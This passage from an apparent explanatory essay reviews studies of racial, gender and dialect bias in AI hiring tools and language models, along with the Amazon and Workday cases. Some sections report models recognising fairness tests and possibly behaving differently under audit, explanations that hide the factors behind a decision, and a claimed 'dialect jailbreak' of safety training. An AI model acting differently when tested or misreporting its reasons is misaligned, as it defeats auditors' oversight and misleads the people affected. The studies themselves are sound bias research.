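(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be luck. It uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differed. If the model had no overall preference, each of those 1,396 pairs would be as likely to favour one candidate as the other, like a coin toss. With b pairs favouring the white candidate and c favouring the Black candidate, the test statistic is

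χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here the value is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so it is not a plausible explanation for this result. For GPT-5.4-mini, a model from 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, which give a value of about 0.6. Chance could easily produce that. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, but the conclusions held when Gao and colleagues allowed for this.

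The table lists the gaps, in percentage points, for all fourteen models, roughly from oldest to newest. A plus sign means the model favoured white names or men. "n.s." (not significant) marks a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
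| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

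No model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, although the small gaps for Gemini and Grok lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, although the smallest of those gaps, for Gemma, also loses significance after the correction.

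Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the change. In their account, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the pattern in its pretraining text, developers then overcorrected, and later methods brought the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after post-training, so they are inferring this from release dates. Release dates can't fully explain the differences between models either, because Meta released its two Llama models four months apart and only the smaller one favoured Black names.

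They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause. That pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the two gaps in the table is about 0.3 across all thirteen models with both results, but roughly zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the study, so only one model shows the pattern before the reversal. It accepted 91 per cent of candidates, which is not very realistic for a screener. Its gap in percentage points was about the same as that of the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment, but relative to the number of callbacks it was much smaller, about 2 per cent compared with 9 per cent.

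A yes-or-no answer about whether to shortlist a candidate could also easily hide a small penalty for the candidate's name, because the answer can stay the same even when the model's score for the candidate changes. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) changed the qualifications on résumés and asked four models to judge them in several ways. In one case, MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers deleted three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three desirable ones. But when they asked only whether to shortlist the engineer, the model answered yes every time.

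Roy and colleagues did look for such a penalty using the more sensitive scores. They compared Indian surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other surnames, and ran a parallel test on American surnames. They found little or no overall bias, but some individual scores differed widely. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar", which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other cases went the other way, so the differences cancel out in the average, but an individual applicant can still lose 23 points for no reason.

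### A different question changes the result

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with white men with similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

These differences are small, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted every candidate who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent would get through. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to get through than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

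The result is also an example of intersectionality. On average, GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.074 points below white ones, a gap barely distinguishable from chance, because the advantage for Black women mostly offset the penalty for Black men. The model might have passed an audit that looked only at race. Gao and colleagues report race gaps for men and women together, so some of their small gaps could hide a similar difference between men and women.

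The pattern extended beyond GPT-3.5. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the same researchers report that all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored women higher, and that most scored Black men lower. Wilson and Caliskan, in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), simulated hiring with a different kind of system, which searches a collection of résumés for the best matches. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that some systems in a simulation of this kind discriminated significantly, especially against Black men.

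GPT-3.5 favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, and women when An and colleagues asked for a score. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither, though it did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. These conflicting results weaken the claim that models used to favour white men and then reversed. GPT-3.5 clearly favoured white men under one prompt, but that result does not show how it treated candidates in general.

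### Preferred for the job but offered less

Questions about pay have tended to produce results less favourable to women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. It used 120 real résumés with varied names or pronouns, and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the candidate, and what to pay. The models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average, with a difference of under three cents in the dollar across all industries combined.

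Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias. That could help explain the split, because "Would you hire her?" is an obvious way to test for discrimination. A question about salary is closer to a request for a prediction, and American women do earn less than men. If the model answers with what a woman would typically earn, and an employer offers that amount, the existing pay gap carries over into her salary. None of the experiments described here has tested this explanation directly.

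Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions a higher average estimate than the female versions, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent.

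However, the versions differed in more than names. In one example, "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Some of the salary difference could therefore reflect the job descriptions. To separate the effects of name and description, Keita and colleagues swapped the name lines and the descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four of the models. With the description held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter and had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. When the models acted as a senior expert, only Llama showed a clear effect. Switching to the masculine description raised the estimate in all four models in both roles.

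Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the total gap. The rest is harder to interpret. A technical lead may really earn more than a people manager, so a model that responds to those words isn't necessarily unfair. But Keita and colleagues cite research in which letters of recommendation described women as warm and men as assertive. If referees describe equally good candidates this way, a model that rewards the masculine words will set lower pay for women even if it ignores their names, and an audit that changes only the name would miss this.

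Salary estimates tended to be highest for the Asian versions and lowest for the white and Native American versions, which does not follow the traditional racial hierarchy. The size of the differences depended heavily on the model. The models usually failed to identify the white versions as white, so these rankings may partly reflect how obvious a candidate's background was.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

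Most audits use short, artificial prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested prompts more like a real employer's. With simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks kept those instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

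The gaps in the experiments were as large as 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. They stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the racial gap disappear in one setting, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An employer could therefore find no bias when testing a model, then introduce it by adding one ordinary sentence to the instructions.

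Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the indication of the candidate's race or gender changed. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or gender. This is relevant to the claim that AI makes discrimination harder to challenge, whichever group the model disfavours, because a rejected applicant who obtained the explanation would see only a plausible reason about skills.

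Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for otherwise similar texts about white and Black candidates and took the difference. After rescaling, this gives a direction u, of length 1, along which the model represents race. For any activation v, the dot product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction. They moved every activation to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

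v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose texts about white candidates average 3 along this direction and texts about Black candidates average 1. Then b is 2, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 2 while leaving everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using different, invented texts. It also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so employers can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o.

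### Current models and tests they can recognise

The best evidence on current models comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). A previous study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro), asking them to rate applicants from 1 to 5, decide yes or no, or rank four applicants.

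None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for making so many. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction either.

A result of "no difference" is only useful if the test could have found one. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in some triage rankings. They measured a large planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study for hiring, but not for lending or triage. The models may therefore still have small biases, particularly outside hiring.

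Another reason for caution is that a model might behave well because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, it ranked them as equal every time. They later asked models what such requests were for. The models always chose a test of fairness from a list of possible purposes, and gave that purpose 89 per cent of the time when answering in their own words.

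But the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those as bias tests just as often. Otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks, and the instructions allowed ties. So the experiment can't show whether the models would have discriminated if they had not recognised the test.

The disguised version is more informative. Its applications varied in quality, and over many trials each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. Only 2 per cent of the models' free answers now mentioned fairness or bias, and there was still no detectable racial penalty. This counts against the idea that the models were fair only because the test was obvious. The multiple-choice question was useless here, because models called 70 per cent of the disguised requests fairness tests, but also 74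 per cent of similar requests that contained no racial comparison.

The concern that models might detect a test applies less to Gao and colleagues' audit than to a side-by-side ranking, because the audit gave each model one candidate at a time, with no otherwise identical candidate for comparison. The invented profiles and one-word answers may still have made it recognizable as a test.

### Why the audits disagree

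Studies tend to differ in several ways at once, so comparing two of them rarely shows which choice caused a different result. Comparisons within a study are more useful. Gao and colleagues gave the same prompt to different models and found that the gap changed direction. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked a different question about the same résumés, women went from being preferred to being offered lower pay. The other experiments show that a company description or a few masculine adjectives can affect the result as much as a candidate's name.

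The order in which candidates are listed matters too. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, being listed first helped a candidate by about a tenth of a position, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or gender. The models that Roy and colleagues tested favored the second résumé instead. They picked the stronger of two résumés far more often when it came second, and two of the models picked the weaker one more than half the time when it came second. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically could therefore disadvantage people because of their surnames, even without any racial bias.

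Auditors can also make mistakes. When Vohra and Ravikiran first reworded their questions, Black candidates appeared to lose 0.32 points. This was because the two groups had received different applications, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers compared matching applications.

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in favour of Black candidates and women, while Vohra and Ravikiran found almost none. Newer models may be more even-handed. The prompts could also explain the difference, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gaps with minimal prompts. Running Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts on the newest models would help to show which explanation is right.

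### Do models reproduce the old hierarchy?

The argument's third premise is that AI reproduces the hierarchy in the records it learned from. Recent evidence from the simplest version of the hiring test counts against this premise. Models trained on text from unequal societies now treat white and Black names about equally, or favour the Black ones, and they treat women at least as well as men. Evidently, a finished model can learn from unequal data without discriminating against the groups that the data disadvantages. If a company replaced recruiters who had a two-point bias against Black applicants with a model that had none, it would reduce this form of discrimination.

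Favouring Black applicants or women is also disparate treatment, and a white man whom a model rejects because of his name has a legitimate complaint. But this bias is evidence against the claim that AI reproduces white male dominance.

Other results give the concern more support. Several older or smaller models offered women less pay, and several models from 2023 and 2024 scored Black men lowest. These results are a reason to repeat the tests on current models and to report results for Black men and Black women separately. Names are also only one clue to a person's background, and models can react differently to other clues, such as dialect.

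A more basic limit is that a paired audit gives both candidates the same education and career, so it can detect disparate treatment but not most disparate impact. If a real Black applicant has less experience because earlier employers discriminated, a model can ignore the name and still prefer a more experienced candidate. Every model in Gao and colleagues' table could have a gap of zero and still shortlist mostly white men from a real pool of applicants.

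## Bias set off by dialect and association

Most of the hiring audits used names to signal race, and the newest models treated applicants with Black and white names about equally. But people also reveal their background in how they write and speak. Researchers call a bias overt if it appears when the text names a group, and covert if it appears when the text only hints at one, for example through dialect. In several experiments, models described Black people favourably as a group but judged a writer harshly for using African American Language.

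### How post-training can hide a bias

A model picks up stereotypes in pretraining, and post-training mostly changes the answers that raters notice and dislike. If a model lists insults when someone asks what Black people are like, raters will mark the answer down and the model will learn to give a kinder one. But raters are unlikely to see the same message in two dialects, so they are unlikely to notice when the model rates one writer as less intelligent. Post-training can therefore change how the model answers when Black people are named without changing its associations with the dialect. An audit that names the group would test only the answers that developers had already fixed.

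### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists study prejudice about speech with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same person, and judge the speaker's character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. Their version, matched-guise probing, has four steps:

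1. Take a tweet in African American Language, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a version in mainstream English with the same meaning ("I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream").
2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each of a list of adjectives as the next word.
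4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions, and repeat with many tweets and several wordings of the sentence.

The score for an adjective x is

q(x) = mean of log [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | mainstream version)].

The prompt never mentions race. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6 per cent after the dialect version and 0.3 per cent after the mainstream one. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm, the score, is 0.69. Because the score is positive, the model associates "lazy" with the dialect. A negative score would mean it associates the word with mainstream English.

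Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets with translations. They added a second set of unpaired tweets because people who write differently often write about different things too. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of surveys, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to choose the words that best described various ethnic groups. For GPT-2 and two other older models, the five adjectives most associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. When the prompt named African Americans instead, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

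The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain the result. Individual features of African American Language, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and tweets with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

The paper's best-known claim, that these covert stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in people, rests on a shaky comparison. The people surveyed chose words to describe a group, whereas the models' top five words are those whose probability differed most between dialects. A word can top that list even if the model gives it a low probability for writers of both dialects.

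### Jobs and criminal sentences

Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match speakers with occupations instead of adjectives. The models associated African American Language with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and mainstream English with psychologist, professor and economist. More prestigious jobs tended to have weaker associations with the dialect, although the strength of the association accounted for only about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige.

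In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. In the first, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American Language and 62.1 per cent when it was in mainstream English. In the second, the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for African American Language and 22.8 per cent for mainstream English. Courts don't decide cases this way, and a model given only a tweet may rely on dialect more than one given a full case file. But the defendant's dialect was irrelevant to the verdict, so any consistent gap is an error.

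The most important comparison for the theory about post-training was between GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, and its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain. Human feedback exacerbated the gap between the two, as Hofmann and colleagues write, but it did so by improving the overt answers, which hid the covert bias without clearly making it worse. Larger models showed more covert bias than smaller ones, even though they were better at processing the dialect.

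### Reward models

Raters can't read every answer, so developers often train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model handles a dialect badly, post-training could add new bias. Hofmann and colleagues noted that common feedback datasets contained no examples teaching a model to treat the two dialects equally.

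Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known, then used software to rewrite the questions and answers in African American Language. The models scored the better answer higher about 4 percentage points less often on the rewritten text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and a reward model correctly scored a refusal higher. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to the answer that gave out a PIN.

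All 17 reward models also gave the rewritten text lower scores overall. This could be partly because the software's sentences sounded odd, since reviewers rated the naturalness of one part of the rewriting process at only about 3 out of 5. On pairs of texts by human writers, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without a question attached, which reward models do not usually score, so neither test is ideal. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the lower overall scores are.

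### When a model sees both dialects

An employer usually compares applicants with each other. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness. The models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini, rated the tweets one at a time, then in pairs.

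The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, an effect size like the one used for word embeddings. Here it is the average difference between the two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

When the models rated tweets separately, the mainstream version did better on nearly every trait. Most effects were small or medium. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. Rating the tweets in pairs made most gaps larger, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by about 52 per cent on average. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. The traits with the largest gaps included articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which a model might take to be partly about how standard the English is. That explains the gaps in intelligence and laziness less convincingly.

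Kondapally and colleagues then told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when the models rated tweets in pairs, but reduced the bias of two of the three models when they rated tweets separately. These results seem to conflict only partly with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models responded more favorably when the prompt named the group, since those prompts named African Americans, not their dialect. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about a group of people without making them as careful about a way of writing.

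The researchers also tried to remove the bias by training Llama further, using its original score for each mainstream tweet as the correct score for both versions. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model rated tweets in pairs, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. A prompt asking for fair ratings sometimes worked better, but its effect varied from run to run. As Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge, equal scores might also hide the bias without removing it, since the training rewards matching scores however the model arrives at them.

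### Stating an identity or implying it

A chatbot's answers can also depend on the user's dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on politics, religion, race and gender. They began some prompts by stating that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, they gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American Language, Singaporean English or standard English.

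Describing the user as Black rather than white raised Gemma's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points. Qwen never refused. Refusals almost disappeared when prompts used the dialect without a biography. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets around the model's safety training.

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. About 98 per cent of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 in the whole experiment were outright policy refusals. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American Language, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no biography. So the dialect did not reduce refusals compared with an ordinary request. The biography increased them, more for a Black user than for a white one. Post-training seems to have made this model more evasive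 when a prompt contains the word "Black", which is also a failure, because the person who mentions his race gets worse service.

Answers to prompts in African American Language were also more negative about their subjects than answers to prompts in standard English, by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the idea that models are more guarded when someone names a group, but the difference is tiny. The dialect prompts were synthetic ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so real users might get different results.

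### Word associations in models that pass the usual tests

Covert bias can also appear when a model sorts words. GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people was at fault, it gave the correct answer, that there was no way to tell, 98 per cent of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and seven other models less directly, using a prompt that lists words in random order and has the model write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each.

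For girls and boys, with humanities and science words, the score is

bias = (humanities words labelled "girl" / all words labelled "girl") + (science words labelled "boy" / all words labelled "boy") − 1.

In one run, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 1 means every label matched the stereotype, 0 means there was no overall pattern, and −1 means every label went against the stereotype. With the labels "white" and "black", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

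Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, the exceptions being those about Asian and Hispanic names. The bias was strongest overall for race, and for sexual orientation it favoured gay people. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the test to medical subjects and found an average score of 0.38, with 0.61 for race. Both studies found more bias in larger models.

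A second test measured bias in choices instead of associations. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other as a secretary. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. When it wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management.

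When GPT-4 did both tests in one prompt, the association score helped to predict the choice. For each one-point rise in the score, the odds of a stereotyped choice were about 2.68 times as high. If a score of 0 meant even odds, a score of 1 would mean a stereotyped choice about 73 per cent of the time. But sorting the words first may have influenced the choice, and Bai and colleagues had designed the two tasks to mirror each other. The bias was smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it said yes 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities.

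### Race or colour?

The word "black" can mean a race or a colour, and people use the colour figuratively for bad things. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this ambiguity by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Because both versions had the same pretraining, this is a cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When asked directly whether "black" went with negative words, guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 49.6 per cent of the time before post-training and 8.1 per cent after. In the word-matching task, where 50 per cent would be neutral, the biased share rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

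Sun and colleagues then examined the internal calculations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. Before post-training, the model represented "black" in the matching task about equally as a race and as a colour. Afterwards it represented the word mainly as a colour, so it probably did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. When the researchers inserted activations from a text that was clearly about race, the biased share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Making race more prominent inside the model reduced the bias, contrary to the reasoning behind deleting race from the input.

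This is the best available account of how post-training can hide a bias, but it also weakens the most alarming results. If a model reads "black" as a colour, its pairing of the word with "agony" is weak evidence of how it treats Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the finished 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5 per cent of the time, below the neutral 50 per cent. That agrees with the name-based hiring audits.

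*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports no bias when models answered direct questions, but in most cases the same models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". Ambiguity cannot explain these pairings, because neither term has a second meaning.

### Newer models

Many recent models can reason, meaning that they write out intermediate steps before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai and colleagues' test on 15 stereotypes that had shown bias in the original. These are the average scores:

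| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is more informative than the GPT one because it compares the same model with and without reasoning, while GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and no comparable effect on harmless associations, such as the negative feel of the word "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". This is possibly because writing out the steps makes a stereotype explicit, and post-training has taught some models to avoid explicit stereotypes. If so, the bias may come back when a company turns reasoning off to save money.

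In November 2026, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* extended the test to a multi-ethnic street variety of Dutch. Seven models tended to match Straattaal words with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. Claude-4.5-sonnet and GPT-5.1 showed some of the strongest effects, and the larger models scored close to the maximum of 1 when the test named the variety and the ethnic groups. But the test measures how strongly models associate Straattaal with these groups, not whether they judge its speakers negatively, and some of the association may be accurate knowledge of who speaks it.

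The experiments on African American Language used older or smaller models, and even Kondapally and colleagues' 2026 study used models from 2024. Because name-based hiring bias changed direction between GPT-3.5 and its successors, it would be a mistake to assume that dialect bias has stayed the same or disappeared.

### From association to harm

These experiments are good evidence that post-training can fix the obvious form of a bias and leave another in place. They are weaker evidence that dialect bias is keeping people from getting jobs. Few résumés contain African American Language, and a tweet doesn't include the qualifications that would normally influence a hiring decision. Kondapally and colleagues say that their ratings do not translate directly into real outcomes, and Bai and colleagues note that psychologists still dispute how well people's implicit associations predict their behavior.

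Dialect is more likely to matter where a system reads informal language, such as interview transcripts, statements to the police or the social media posts that some employers analyse. A useful experiment would give current models full interview transcripts that present the same qualifications in both dialects, then measure how the models' ratings affect the employer's decision.

If such a bias does affect decisions, it would be difficult to challenge. A rejected applicant would probably never learn that dialect had lowered the score. In American law, penalising a dialect might count as disparate impact, though an employer could defend the penalty more easily when hiring a copy editor than when hiring a warehouse worker. Asking a model to check its own answers for bias may not help, since GPT-4 largely failed to detect it when Bai and colleagues asked it to do so.

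Speakers could avoid the penalty by switching to mainstream English, as many already do at work. Falbo and LaCroix (2021), in *Est-ce que vous compute?*, argue that the pressure to switch is itself a harm. People from marginalised groups often have to choose between suppressing part of their identity and losing opportunities, and automated systems could force that choice on them in more of daily life. A hiring system might then show no gap between Black and white applicants because the Black applicants had learned to hide how they speak.

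## Discrimination by AI systems in use

An audit with invented applicants shows what a model would do, but an employer might ignore a biased score or never ask for one. Evidence that AI has harmed people has to come from observing what happened to them. Showing that it made discrimination worse also requires comparing the system with the recruiters, police officers or social workers who would otherwise have decided, and few of the well-known cases include that comparison.

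### Two hiring tools

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the best-known case. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to score applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

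Amazon's engineers made the models neutral towards the terms they had found to be a problem, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't use other words to the same effect. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can learn from past résumés to prefer men, but nobody has shown that a woman was denied a job because of it.

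The lawsuit against Workday, by contrast, concerns software that employers use on a huge scale. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that none had hired him. He alleges that one company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another turned him down for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which could indicate his race even to software that has no photo of him.

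A rejection sent in the middle of the night suggests that a machine made the decision, but the machine could have been applying a simple rule that had nothing to do with race. The long run of rejections is also hard to interpret. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported by the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. This would happen far more often to less competitive applicants.

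Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Workday had argued that the discrimination statutes don't cover software vendors. Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if employers hand it the task of rejecting applicants. At the hearing, the court had asked about a vendor that sold employers a tool that secretly screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. Under Workday's argument, seemingly nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers wouldn't know and the statutes wouldn't cover the vendor. In May 2025 the same court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join.

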